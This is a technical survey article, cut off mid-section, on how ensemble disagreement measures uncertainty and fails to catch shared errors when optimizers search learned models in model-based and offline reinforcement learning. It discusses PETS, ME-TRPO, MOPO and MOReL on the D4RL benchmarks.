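# Ensemble uncertainty under optimization in model-based and offline reinforcement learning

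## Learned predictors, optimizers and what disagreement measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by maximizing a numerical reward. Trying actions in the real world is slow and can be dangerous, so many methods train the agent using learned predictors, which are neural networks that estimate what an action will lead to or how much reward it will bring. These networks make errors where training data is scarce, and an agent that seeks high predicted reward tends to favour actions for which the errors raise that prediction. A common safeguard is to train several networks on the same task and penalize predictions on which they disagree. This assumes that networks that are wrong will be wrong in different ways, an assumption that is especially likely to fail when the agent searches for high reward.

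### One control task

HalfCheetah is a task in a physics simulator in which a flat, two-legged figure has to run forward. The figure's *state* is a list of 17 numbers giving its posture and speeds, and an *action* is six numbers, one torque for each joint. Many times a second, the agent reads the state and picks an action, and the simulator computes the next state and a *reward*, which is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. A *policy*, called a controller in robotics, is a rule that turns states into actions. The aim is to find a policy that collects the most reward over time, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ is just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts about 37 percent, and the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is 100 steps.

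An agent that is given the equations of motion can use classical planning. Without them, it must learn from recorded steps. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) divides the methods for doing this by what they learn. Model-based methods learn a *dynamics model*, a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, often with the reward. Feeding the predicted states back in as inputs produces an imagined run, or *rollout*. An *optimizer* then searches for high reward inside the model by planning a sequence of actions or adjusting a policy.

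Model-free methods learn the policy or its value directly, without simulating what happens next. They usually use a *Q-function*, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. With a good Q-function, the agent can choose between two torques by comparing their estimates.

No single recorded step contains a Q-value, since the value covers the whole future. The Bellman update gets round this. The value of an action should equal the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next. So the learner takes a recorded step (state s, action a, reward r, next state s′), finds the action a′ that the current policy would choose at s′, looks up its own present estimate for that choice, and forms a target:

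target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Training repeatedly moves Q(s, a) toward the target across the data. With an exact table of every state and action, this converges to the true values. With a neural network, convergence isn't guaranteed, and the weak point is the next action, a′. The recorded data supply the next state, s′, but the policy chooses a′, and the data may contain nothing like it.

### How search turns error into overestimation

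Suppose every action is truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, which averages about 1.5 with ten actions and 3.2 with a thousand. Choosing the highest estimate therefore creates an upward bias even though each estimate is unbiased, and searching more actions increases it. Bellman updates then propagate this bias. If every target is 0.1 too high and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the accumulated overestimate is 0.1 + 0.099 + 0.098 + … = 10.

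Real errors are worse than this idealized noise because they are largest where data are scarce. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out that training pushes the policy toward whatever the Q-function rates highest. If the Q-function overrates an off-distribution action (one unlike those in its training data), the policy will learn to produce it. With a dynamics model, a rollout can also drift into unfamiliar states. The optimizer can then use the model's errors to increase predicted reward at the expense of real reward. This is called *model exploitation*, and researchers had already seen it in model-based work with live data. Ibarz and colleagues describe it in physical robots that used a video-prediction model to plan how to push and rearrange objects. The planner exploited inaccuracies in the model and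 the reward function, and performance was inconsistent.

An agent that can still act in its environment can correct an overestimate. It tries the overrated lunge, lands on its back and records a poor reward, and the next round of training lowers the estimate. Overestimation even does some good here, because it leads the agent to try actions it has misjudged. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns from a fixed dataset with no new interaction, so it never tries the lunge. The error stays, and each Bellman update spreads it to preceding states. Levine and colleagues reproduce a HalfCheetah experiment in which a standard algorithm's performance first improved during offline training and then fell sharply. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the drop, even though it looks like overfitting.

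The benchmark D4RL gives a sense of scale. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released fixed datasets for HalfCheetah and two other simulated runners, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, along with mazes, a robotic hand, traffic and driving. For the runners, the datasets differ in the behaviour that produced them:

- *random*: a million steps from a policy with random, untrained weights;
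- *medium*: a million steps from a policy whose training the researchers stopped partway;
- *medium-replay*, which the paper's appendix calls "mixed": everything recorded while a policy was learning its way up to the medium level, some 100,000 to 200,000 steps;
- *medium-expert*: two million steps, half from an expert and half from weaker behaviour.

Results appear as a normalized score, 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score). Zero is the return from uniformly random actions and 100 is the return of an expert, though scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100. For the runners, the expert is an agent trained by soft actor-critic (SAC) with live interaction. SAC is a standard algorithm that learns a Q-function and a policy together.

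Fu and colleagues trained SAC, whose online performance defines a score of 100, on the medium datasets alone. It scored −4.3 on HalfCheetah, worse than random actions, 0.8 on Hopper and 0.9 on Walker2d, where its raw return was 44 and the online agent's was 4,592. Plain imitation of the HalfCheetah data scored 36.1, so the data contained usable behaviour that SAC failed to retain. SAC did better on the random datasets, scoring 30.5, 11.3 and 4.1 respectively, although the behaviour in them was far worse. A likely reason is that they cover the possible actions more fully. Levine and colleagues observe that if the recorded behaviour is uniformly random, no action is off-distribution and even unmodified algorithms can do well. The random policies in D4RL are not uniform, but they probably leave fewer untried actions for an optimizer to find.

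D4RL is still in use, for example in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), which uses the medium and medium-expert datasets for all three locomotion tasks.

### Ensembles and pessimism

One way to keep an optimizer from relying on wrong predictions is to estimate which predictions are reliable. An *ensemble*, a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights, is meant to help with this. Textbook practice also gives each network its own resampled copy of the data, but Levine and colleagues note that earlier work found little benefit in this, and most systems rely on the random starting weights. The hope is that plentiful data will lead the networks to the same answer, and that where data are scarce, their different starting weights will lead them to different ones. This *disagreement* is usually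 measured by the standard deviation of their predictions.

Ensemble disagreement is supposed to track *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and which more data would remove. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself. If HalfCheetah ran on ground that slipped at random, for example, no amount of data would let a model predict the next step exactly. When every ensemble member outputs both a mean and a variance, the total predicted variance is the average of the members' variances, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty, plus the variance of their means, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a similar convention for classifiers, in which practitioners often read the members' own uncertainty as aleatoric and the disagreement between them as epistemic. Only epistemic uncertainty indicates missing data, so an agent trained offline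 might want to avoid it specifically.

*Ensemble pessimism* turns the warning into a lower score. It comes in two generic forms. One subtracts a multiple of the disagreement:

pessimistic value = mean − λ · standard deviation

The other rule takes the lowest prediction of any member. Either rule can apply to a Q-function or to the reward predicted inside a dynamics model. λ sets how much predicted reward the agent will give up to avoid a unit of disagreement, and it is hard to choose offline. Fu and colleagues criticize earlier work for tuning such settings by running candidate policies in the simulator, which a user with only a dataset cannot do. They recommend tuning on some tasks and reporting results on others.

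Pessimism needs a better uncertainty estimate than exploration, where such estimates were used earlier. Levine and colleagues argue that an exploring agent can tolerate a poor estimate as long as good behaviour is among the options it leaves open. An offline agent uses the estimate directly to decide how far to trust the Q-function. If the estimate is too wide, the agent stops learning, and if it is too narrow, the optimizer can exploit errors in the Q-function. In 2020, Levine and colleagues judged that methods without explicit uncertainty estimates worked better in practice, but added that better estimates might change this.

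The best known of those alternatives is *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), introduced by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It adds a training term that lowers the Q-values of actions the policy favours and raises those of actions in the data. With enough weight on that term, the policy's average value under the learned Q-function is a lower bound on its true value, and no ensemble is needed. In the D4RL tests, CQL scored 44.4 on the HalfCheetah medium data, compared with −4.3 for SAC. Its known drawback is excessive caution about actions that are merely rare in the data. Kim and Oh (2026) are still working to reduce this in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

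### Spread is not error

Pessimism needs to know how wrong a prediction is. Disagreement reports how far apart several predictions are. The relation between the two is exact and takes a few lines of algebra. Let the members predict f₁ to f_M with mean f̄, and let the true value be y. Each member's error splits into its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

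Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from a mean sum to zero, which leaves

average of (fᵢ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)²

In words, the average squared error of a member is the variance of the predictions plus the squared error of their mean. Machine learning researchers usually credit this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, who called the variance term "ambiguity". They used it to show that the squared error of the averaged prediction is lower than the members' average squared error by exactly the variance, so for them disagreement measured the benefit of averaging. Pessimistic methods instead treat disagreement as a warning of error, but it measures only the variance, not the squared error of the mean. As *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses*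 (2022) notes, ambiguity does not depend on the target, so the disagreement would be the same whatever the true value y.

A small example shows how this can affect an optimizer's choice. Five ensemble members rate three actions. Action A, which appears in the data, has a true value of 1. Actions B and C, which do not, each have a true value of 0.

| Action | True value | Five predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean − 1 × s.d. | Minimum | Average squared error |
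|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 0.004 |
| B | 0 | 5, 1, 8, −2, 3 | 3.0 | 3.41 | −0.41 | −2 | 20.6 |
| C | 0 | 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.6, 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.44 | 2.4 | 6.254 |

An optimizer that uses only the mean picks B. A penalty with λ = 1 lowers B's score from 3 to −0.41, but the optimizer then picks C, which has the same low true value as B. The members' average squared error on C is 6.254, of which 0.004 is variance and 6.25 is the squared error of their mean. This second part is a *shared error*, which all the members make alike, so their disagreement does not show it.

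Tuning λ does not help because A and C have the same spread, so any λ lowers both scores by the same amount and C stays 1.5 ahead. The optimizer picks B when λ is below about 0.15 and C when it is above, and it never picks A. Taking the minimum across members also selects C. Adding members would not help either if their predictions clustered around 2.5, as those of these five do.

The example is contrived, and how useful these guards are depends on how often a real optimizer meets something like C. Such cases would be rare if errors coincided only by chance, but networks that share an architecture, a dataset and a training procedure have many common causes of error. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) demonstrates one of them in a one-dimensional example. The networks in its ensemble learned from a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, with almost no noise, and flattens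 out on the right, where the noise is large. Regularization, the pressure toward simple solutions that most training includes, kept the networks from recovering the oscillations. On the left, the ensemble's prediction was plainly wrong while its epistemic estimate stayed low, so a penalty on disagreement alone would not have kept an agent away. The members' own variance estimates absorbed the error instead, so the ensemble reported noise where there was hardly any.

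Jiménez and colleagues also found that disagreement understates even the variance. Disagreement among ten networks trained on one dataset measures the effect of random initialization, but not how much the predictions would have changed with a different dataset. When they drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each, they found more variance than the ordinary ensemble had estimated. Resampling the data did not close the gap. They advise treating such estimates as lower bounds on epistemic uncertainty and checking for bias separately on held-out data. That check works only near the dataset, because there is no data to hold out in the distant regions where an offline optimizer is likely to search.

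*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and disputes that disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty at all. It argues that disagreement collapses below the epistemic uncertainty where the training objective determines the predictor, and is leftover noise from the starting weights elsewhere. Compared with exact Bayesian inference from a prior of width τ, the ensemble misstates the epistemic variance by a factor of (α/τ)², where α is the scale of the starting weights, which engineers choose for other reasons. This objection may be less damaging to ensemble pessimism than it sounds, because adjusting λ can correct a scale error that is the same everywhere. But λ cannot correct a wrong ranking, in which a bad prediction shows no more disagreement than a good one, as with C and A.

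Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested how well disagreement among learned dynamics models ranks their actual errors. Higher disagreement went with larger error near the training data, but the ranking deteriorated away from it. Vakalis also tested a score, fixed in advance, that combined disagreement with a measure of how far an input lies from the training data. This score ranked errors worse in environments held out from its design, while plain disagreement stayed informative there. An optimizer adds another difficulty because it selects for errors that raise predicted reward and, once disagreement is penalized, for those that do so without raising disagreement.

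## PETS: planning through an ensemble of dynamics models

An ensemble can guide an optimizer without any penalty on disagreement among its members. The best-known such system is PETS ("probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling"), from Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. PETS chooses actions without a policy network. At every step, it uses an ensemble of dynamics models to search for a good sequence of actions, executes the first action, and searches again.

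### How PETS picks an action

Learning starts with one trial of random actions. Five networks then train on the recorded steps to predict the change in state. Each gets its own resampled copy of the data: from N steps the program draws N with replacement, so some steps appear several times and others not at all. Each network outputs a variance as well as a mean. For a single number in the state, the training loss is

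loss = (predicted mean − true value)² / variance + log variance

A small predicted variance increases the penalty for a prediction error, and the logarithm term penalizes a large variance. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error at that input. Away from the training data, the loss doesn't constrain the predicted variance, and Chua and colleagues saw it collapse to zero or grow extremely large. They fixed this by keeping the variance between the lowest and highest values found in training.

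To score a candidate sequence of actions, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called *particles*. For each particle, one ensemble member predicts a distribution over the next state, and PETS samples a state from it. This repeats with each action until the planning horizon. *Trajectory sampling*, the rule for assigning members to particles, has two versions. In TS1, every particle gets a randomly chosen member at each step. In TS∞, a particle keeps the same member for the whole rollout, as if that member were the true physics. TS∞ makes it possible to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by comparing particles that share a member with particles that do not. TS1 mixes the two and overstates how random the environment is. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) correct this with a method called Infoprop in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*.

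The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) generates the candidate sequences by drawing a batch of action sequences from a probability distribution, scoring them, shifting the distribution toward the best ones, and drawing again. In one test on HalfCheetah, Chua and colleagues used five rounds of 500 candidates. The agent then executes only the first action of the chosen plan, observes the real next state, and plans again. At the end of the trial, PETS adds the new steps to the dataset and trains the ensemble members again.

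### What averaging does with disagreement

The score of a plan is its reward summed over time steps and averaged over particles:

score = Σₜ (1/20) Σₚ r(state of particle p at step t, action at step t)

PETS subtracts nothing for disagreement. In the earlier example with three actions, it would therefore pick B, on which the members disagreed most.

Disagreement between ensemble members affects a plan's score only by changing the average reward across particles. HalfCheetah's reward is linear in speed, so a plan that brings half the particles to a speed of 2 at the next step and half to 8 scores the same for that step as one that brings every particle to 5. The disagreement can lower the average later in the rollout, because torques timed for one speed are mistimed for another and some particles stumble. A plan that works under all five members therefore tends to beat one that works under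 a single member, but an error shared by all five keeps the particles together and the average high.

Chua and colleagues describe a related benefit at long horizons. Once the particles have drifted far apart, distant rewards hardly depend on the planned actions, so the planner effectively ignores what the models cannot predict. Deterministic models lack this mechanism and performed poorly on HalfCheetah when the horizon was too long.

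### Benchmarks and ablations

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching and pushing with a seven-jointed robot arm, and HalfCheetah. On all four it matched the final performance of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard model-free algorithm, in fewer than 100 trials. On HalfCheetah it needed an eighth as many real steps as SAC and 1/125 as many as PPO. The learning curves are flattering because they plot the highest reward reached so far, which cannot fall. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) reimplemented PETS and plotted the average return instead, warning that PETS may look worse on this measure.

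The ablations varied two things: whether the networks predicted a variance, and whether there was one network or several. The ranking by final performance was:

1. an ensemble of probabilistic networks
2. a single probabilistic network
3. an ensemble of deterministic networks
4. a single deterministic network

The probabilistic ensemble did best on every task except cartpole. How particles were propagated through the models, including the choice between TS1 and TS∞, made only a minor difference. The probabilistic ensemble also performed better and more consistently when Chua and colleagues added random noise to the actions, with a standard deviation of up to 20 percent of the action range.

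One network with a variance output outranked an ensemble without it, which is odd because the simulated physics is deterministic and leaves no randomness for the variance to describe. The variance may instead reflect the network's own errors, as it did in the oscillating curve of Jiménez and colleagues. Boney and colleagues found that training a network to predict a variance made learning more stable, even though their planner used only the mean. They also found that a single network did almost as well as PETS in the early episodes when they trained it after each episode for much longer than PETS's five passes through the data. The ensemble may therefore have helped partly by compensating for short training.

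### ME-TRPO: stopping by vote

PETS uses its models for planning, whereas *model-ensemble trust-region policy optimization* (ME-TRPO) uses them to train a policy, which can adapt to a model's errors over thousands of rollouts. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) first showed the problem with a single model on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. During each round of policy training, the predicted return rose while the real return fell. Stopping early based on predicted returns from held-out starting states was not enough, because the same model still estimated the returns and tended to make "consistent mistakes".

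ME-TRPO trains several deterministic networks on the same data, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. As in TS1, a randomly chosen member predicts each step of a rollout. The policy learns from these rollouts by TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move it. After every five updates, the program runs the new policy and the old one in each of the K models and computes

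share in favour = (1/K) · number of models in which the new policy's return is higher

Training continues while this share exceeds 70 percent. If it stays at or below that level for 25 updates, the agent collects another 3,000 steps of data in the real environment, or 6,000 for the Humanoid task.

Kurutach and colleagues compared 1, 5, 10 and 20 models and found that performance kept improving with more models, most clearly on HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The full method matched model-free algorithms with about a hundredth of the data. Mixing members within a rollout mattered. When each step instead used the mean or median of five predictions, performance on HalfCheetah declined late in training, and keeping one member for a whole episode could also let the policy overfit. The sampling rule had only a small effect in PETS, perhaps because PETS starts each search almost from scratch,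 while a policy carries what it has learned from the models' errors into the next update.

This kind of vote catches a policy that exploits one or two members, but it is much weaker against a shared error. With five members, at least four must predict improvement, since three would be only 60 percent. Suppose a change to the policy is worthless and each member has a 50 percent chance of wrongly predicting improvement. If their errors are independent, the change will pass 19 percent of the time. If they all make the same error, it will pass 50 percent of the time, the same as with a single model, however many members there are. The vote also ignores the size of each predicted gain or loss, so a policy passes if it gains 1 point in four models and loses 100 in the fifth. And because the policy was trained on the same models that vote, it may already be fitted to errors they share.

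Kurutach and colleagues also tried using the policy's real return, which no learned model can distort, to decide when to stop optimizing the policy. Surprisingly, this was not the best rule, because it was too cautious. The agent explored less, so the models ended up worse.

### What replanning and new data repair

That result suggests that PETS and ME-TRPO are both protected by continued data collection, which does not depend on disagreement. Trying an overrated action, such as the lunge described earlier, and retraining on the result lowers the estimate even if every member made the same error. However, PETS retrains only at the end of a trial, so until then the planner may choose the lunge again whenever a similar posture comes up. Replanning limits the damage because each new plan starts from the real posture instead of the imagined one, which keeps the error from compounding over the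 length of the plan.

Retraining comes too late to correct some mistakes. Frauenknecht and colleagues call an action *unviable* if it eventually leads to failure. For example, a car might enter an icy bend too fast to stay on the road. For several seconds, its controller could observe the true speed and replan with perfect accuracy, but it still couldn't prevent the crash. In simulation, the crash provides useful data and the simulator resets, but a real robot may be too damaged for another trial.

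The agent discovers overestimates by trying the overrated behavior, but underestimates persist because they lead it to avoid the behavior that would reveal them. Boney and colleagues note that a model with no data on an alternative may wrongly predict that it is bad, in which case the agent never tries it. For example, if all ensemble members underrate a faster gait, the planner will keep avoiding it and never collect the data needed to correct them.

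Several methods use ensemble disagreement to seek out missing data. PEARL, a controller from *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), builds on PETS and first explores the states where predictive variance is highest. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) adds the variance between members to the Q-value as a bonus when the agent acts in the real environment. When the agent trains on imagined steps, the method gives high-variance steps less weight, down to a minimum of half. But a gait that every member underrates by the same amount gets no disagreement bonus, so the agent would find it only by chance.

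In offline reinforcement learning, only replanning remains, once someone deploys the agent.

### Searching harder

Better search helps when the model is accurate. Chua and colleagues checked this by letting the planner use the HalfCheetah simulator in place of the learned networks. With 2,500 candidates each, CEM earned far more reward than random sampling. With a learned model, a better search can also find larger errors in the model. Boney and colleagues tested this by replacing CEM with Adam, an optimizer that follows the gradient of predicted reward with respect to the actions.

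Their first example was a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. A single network learned to predict the process from about 500,000 steps of operation under conventional controllers. The Adam optimizer then ran for 10,000 iterations on a 300-step plan to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. The plan changed the valve settings abruptly, and the network had not learned the effects of such settings from its training data. As a result, the reactor's behaviour departed widely from the prediction, and its pressure exceeded the safety limit.

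Boney and colleagues next compared predicted with achieved reward for plans made after five episodes of training. On the pole-and-cart task, which has one control, the two matched with either optimizer. On HalfCheetah, which has six, the planner exploited the model's errors, noticeably with CEM and badly with Adam. They then ran three PETS ensembles, already trained with CEM for 300 HalfCheetah episodes, each for five episodes with four planners.

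| Planner | Average return |
|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 ± 2,865 |
| CEM with familiarity penalty | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam | failed |
| Adam with familiarity penalty | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

Adam on its own has no score because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. The familiarity penalty comes from a *denoising autoencoder*, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from recorded trajectories. The network reconstructs unfamiliar trajectories poorly, and the planner subtracts a multiple of the squared reconstruction error from the predicted reward. The penalty improved CEM by less than the variation between runs, but it also stopped Adam from failing, which is unlikely to be noise.

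An ensemble that had worked with one planner for 300 episodes thus failed as soon as a stronger planner replaced it. The experiment does not show what kind of error Adam found. Because PETS only averages over the ensemble, Adam may have found plans like action B, with a high mean and wide disagreement, which a disagreement penalty would have ruled out. It may just as well have found plans like action C, where the models share an error that such a penalty would have missed. A familiarity penalty can discourage both kinds of plan, and the comparison did not include a planner that penalized disagreement.

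Staying close to familiar trajectories is a disadvantage when the agent can still collect data. When trained from scratch, a single network with the familiarity penalty learned to run within a few episodes, but it stopped improving after about ten and never performed as well as PETS. Boney and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a lack of exploration.

The comparison in *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) is more reassuring. Dream-MPC also plans by following gradients, but it does little search. A policy proposes five action sequences, and the planner improves each with one gradient step. Predicted and actual returns differed little on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with one motor, across three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning kept the errors small, and add that models of other environments may be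 less accurate. This version of Dream-MPC used one dynamics model without an uncertainty penalty, so the result is not evidence that ensembles help. Acrobot also has only one control, and Boney and colleagues had found no exploitation in that setting either. On other tasks, longer horizons and more gradient steps sometimes lowered performance, possibly because of model error.

### TD-MPC2 and ensembles of Q-functions

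The main version of Dream-MPC builds on *TD-MPC2*, a planning system that Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) applied to 104 control tasks with the same settings. TD-MPC2 has a single dynamics model, which predicts a compressed representation of the state, and an ensemble of five Q-functions. The planner uses the dynamics model to look three steps ahead and a Q-value to estimate the return after that, so much of a plan's score depends on the Q-functions. During training, the target for each Q-function uses the lower of two estimates from randomly chosen members, a mild form of ensemble pessimism. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for this kind of research, uses the same training rule. The standard planning objective does not penalize disagreement among the Q-functions.

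For offline and multi-task learning, Hansen and colleagues proposed an uncertainty estimate that Spieler and Behnke adopted for Dream-MPC:

penalty = 0.01 × mean of the Q-values × standard deviation of the Q-values

Adding this penalty to an already trained TD-MPC2 planner did not help. The average score fell from 657 to 652 on eight DeepMind Control Suite tasks and from 761 to 166 on eight HumanoidBench tasks, and the success rate fell from 0.67 to 0.62 on eight Meta-World manipulation tasks. Nearly all of the HumanoidBench drop came from one task, Reach, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399, while the average of the other seven fell from 150 to 133. The penalty's formula may explain this. Doubling every reward doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, which quadruples the penalty but only doubles the predicted return. A fixed coefficient therefore penalizes tasks with large returns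 most heavily relative to their returns, and Reach has by far the largest returns of the eight.

Spieler and Behnke also measured how well disagreement between five Q-functions ranked their errors on Dog Run, a running task with 38 controls. They used BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2 whose policy imitates the planner. The rank correlation between disagreement and absolute error was 0.68 both when the policy acted alone and with TD-MPC2's sampling planner, but 0.46 with Dream-MPC. Spieler and Behnke suggest that gradient planning stays close to the policy's actions and so produces fewer off-distribution inputs. Alternatively, because Dream-MPC penalizes disagreement, it may avoid the errors that disagreement reveals and keep those it misses. Results from a single task cannot distinguish between these explanations.

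## MOPO and MOReL: penalizing or ending uncertain rollouts

An agent trained offline cannot correct its dynamics model by trying actions in the real environment. Two methods from May 2020, MOPO and MOReL, use an ensemble to limit what the agent can gain from a simulated rollout. MOPO lowers the reward of uncertain steps, while MOReL ends the rollout when it reaches one. Both methods have a theorem about the agent's true return, but in both cases the code that produced the published scores departs from the theorem.

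### Short rollouts from recorded states

MOPO modifies *model-based policy optimization* (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, designed for agents that still collect data. Between rounds of data collection, MBPO does three things:

1. It fits an ensemble of probabilistic networks, like those in PETS, to the recorded steps.
2. It picks recorded states at random and runs the current policy from each of them for k steps inside the ensemble, with a randomly chosen member predicting each step.
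3. It trains SAC on the imagined steps.

With these *branched rollouts*, the model only has to be accurate for k steps, even if an episode lasts 1,000, because every rollout starts from a state that really occurred. The Q-function estimates the reward beyond those k steps. On Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. On Hopper, single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from.

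In the theory behind MBPO, Janner and colleagues bound the gap between true and predicted return using ε_m, the model's error on the recorded data, and ε_π, the distance between the current policy and the one that collected the data. Lengthening a rollout from k steps to k + 1 removes an amount proportional to γ^k·ε_π from the bound and adds an amount proportional to ε_m + 2ε_π. The addition is always larger, so the bound is tightest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all.

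Janner and colleagues pointed this out themselves, then found that as the policy changed, error grew more slowly for models trained on more data. If the model's error under the current policy, ε_m′, replaces the worst-case estimate, an extra rollout step helps as long as ε_m′ is below γ^k·ε_π. This supports short rollouts with an accurate model. In offline training, however, the policy keeps moving away from a fixed dataset, so nothing keeps ε_m′ small.

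### MOPO's lower bound

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, first ran MBPO on fixed datasets, where it did surprisingly well but inconsistently. They then looked for a penalty that would make the predicted return a safe underestimate of the true return.

Write J(π) for a policy's true return and Ĵ(π) for its return in the model. Suppose the policy runs in the model for j steps and in the real environment from then on. Moving the switch one step later replaces one real transition with a predicted one. The effect on the return depends on

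G(s, a) = true value of the predicted next state − true value of the real next state

with both values averaged over any randomness. Moving the switch all the way from the start of the run to infinity and adding up the changes gives an exact result:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ · (discounted sum of G along π's rollouts in the model)

Nobody can compute G without knowing the true values. But if no reward exceeds r_max in size, no value exceeds r_max/(1−γ), and therefore

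|G(s, a)| ≤ c · d(s, a), with c = r_max/(1−γ)

Here d is the *total variation distance* between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, which measures how differently they assign probability.

Now suppose that some computable penalty u(s, a) is at least as large as d(s, a) at every state and action. Yu and colleagues define a new reward,

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a), with λ = γc

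and prove that a policy's return under r̃ in the model never exceeds its true return. If π̂ is the policy with the highest penalized return, then for every other policy π

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ · (discounted sum of u along π's rollouts in the model)

The factor of 2 arises because the penalty lowers π's score, and model error may also lower it by up to the same amount. If π is the policy that collected the data, u should be small along its rollouts, so π̂ should do nearly as well as π, or better.

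The theorem requires u to bound the error everywhere because an optimizer compares many policies, and a region where u is too small can raise the score of any policy that goes there. For a single policy fixed in advance, u would only need to cover the error on average along that policy's rollouts.

### Noise estimates, not disagreement

The program that Yu and colleagues ran uses a different penalty:

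r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, Σᵢ is the noise that member i predicts in the next state and reward, and the norm combines the coordinates into one number. Seven networks contribute to the maximum, and the five most accurate on held-out data generate the rollouts. Rollouts on D4RL last one or five steps, and λ lies between 0.5 and 5. Yu and colleagues write that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" but is accurate enough to work well in practice.

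MOPO's penalty uses only the members' own noise estimates, the part of an ensemble's variance that researchers usually interpret as aleatoric. It leaves out the spread of their means, so it does not measure disagreement between members. If one member predicts a speed of 2 and another a speed of 8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between their predictions adds nothing to the penalty.

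Later papers often misdescribe how MOPO and MOReL measure uncertainty. *UNIQ* (2026) lists MOPO among methods that penalize "model ensemble disagreement", and the textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-style methods in general the same way. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest predicted standard deviation and credits it to both MOPO and MOReL, although MOReL measures disagreement. *VIPO* (2025) correctly describes MOPO's penalty as "max-aleatoric".

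MOPO's penalty uses the ensemble members' noise estimates, so it can catch some shared errors that MOReL's disagreement test misses. It would have caught the one in the oscillating curve of Jiménez and colleagues, which showed up in the members' noise estimates but not in their disagreement. This advantage is limited to regions with data, because the noise estimates are unreliable elsewhere, as Chua and colleagues found with PETS. In random environments, the penalty also discourages steps that are noisy but well understood, however much data there is. The D4RL running tasks are deterministic, so their scores don't reflect this drawback.

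### MOReL's boundary

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions is guaranteed to be at most α. An unknown pair sends the agent to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave, and it receives a reward of −κ at every step there.

Suppose that no reward exceeds R_max in size, that κ = R_max, and that the model starts its runs from the true distribution of starting states. Then for every policy

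pessimistic value ≤ true value + 2γR_max·α/(1−γ)²

pessimistic value ≥ true value − 2γR_max·α/(1−γ)² − 2R_max/(1−γ) · E[γ^T]

where T is the number of steps the policy takes in the real environment before it reaches an unknown pair. The upper bound guards against exploitation, since no policy can look much better in the model than it is. The lower bound gives the price of caution. It is low for a policy that stays in known territory for a long time, because γ^T is then close to zero. Kidambi and colleagues also construct an environment in which any offline algorithm must lose almost this much, so the price mainly reflects missing data.

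The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, so it is very sensitive to α. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, every return lies between −100 and 100. An α of 0.01 allows an overestimate of 198, nearly the full width of that range. To keep the overestimate below 2, α must be about 0.0001 or smaller.

In practice, MOReL trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

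disc(s, a) = maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

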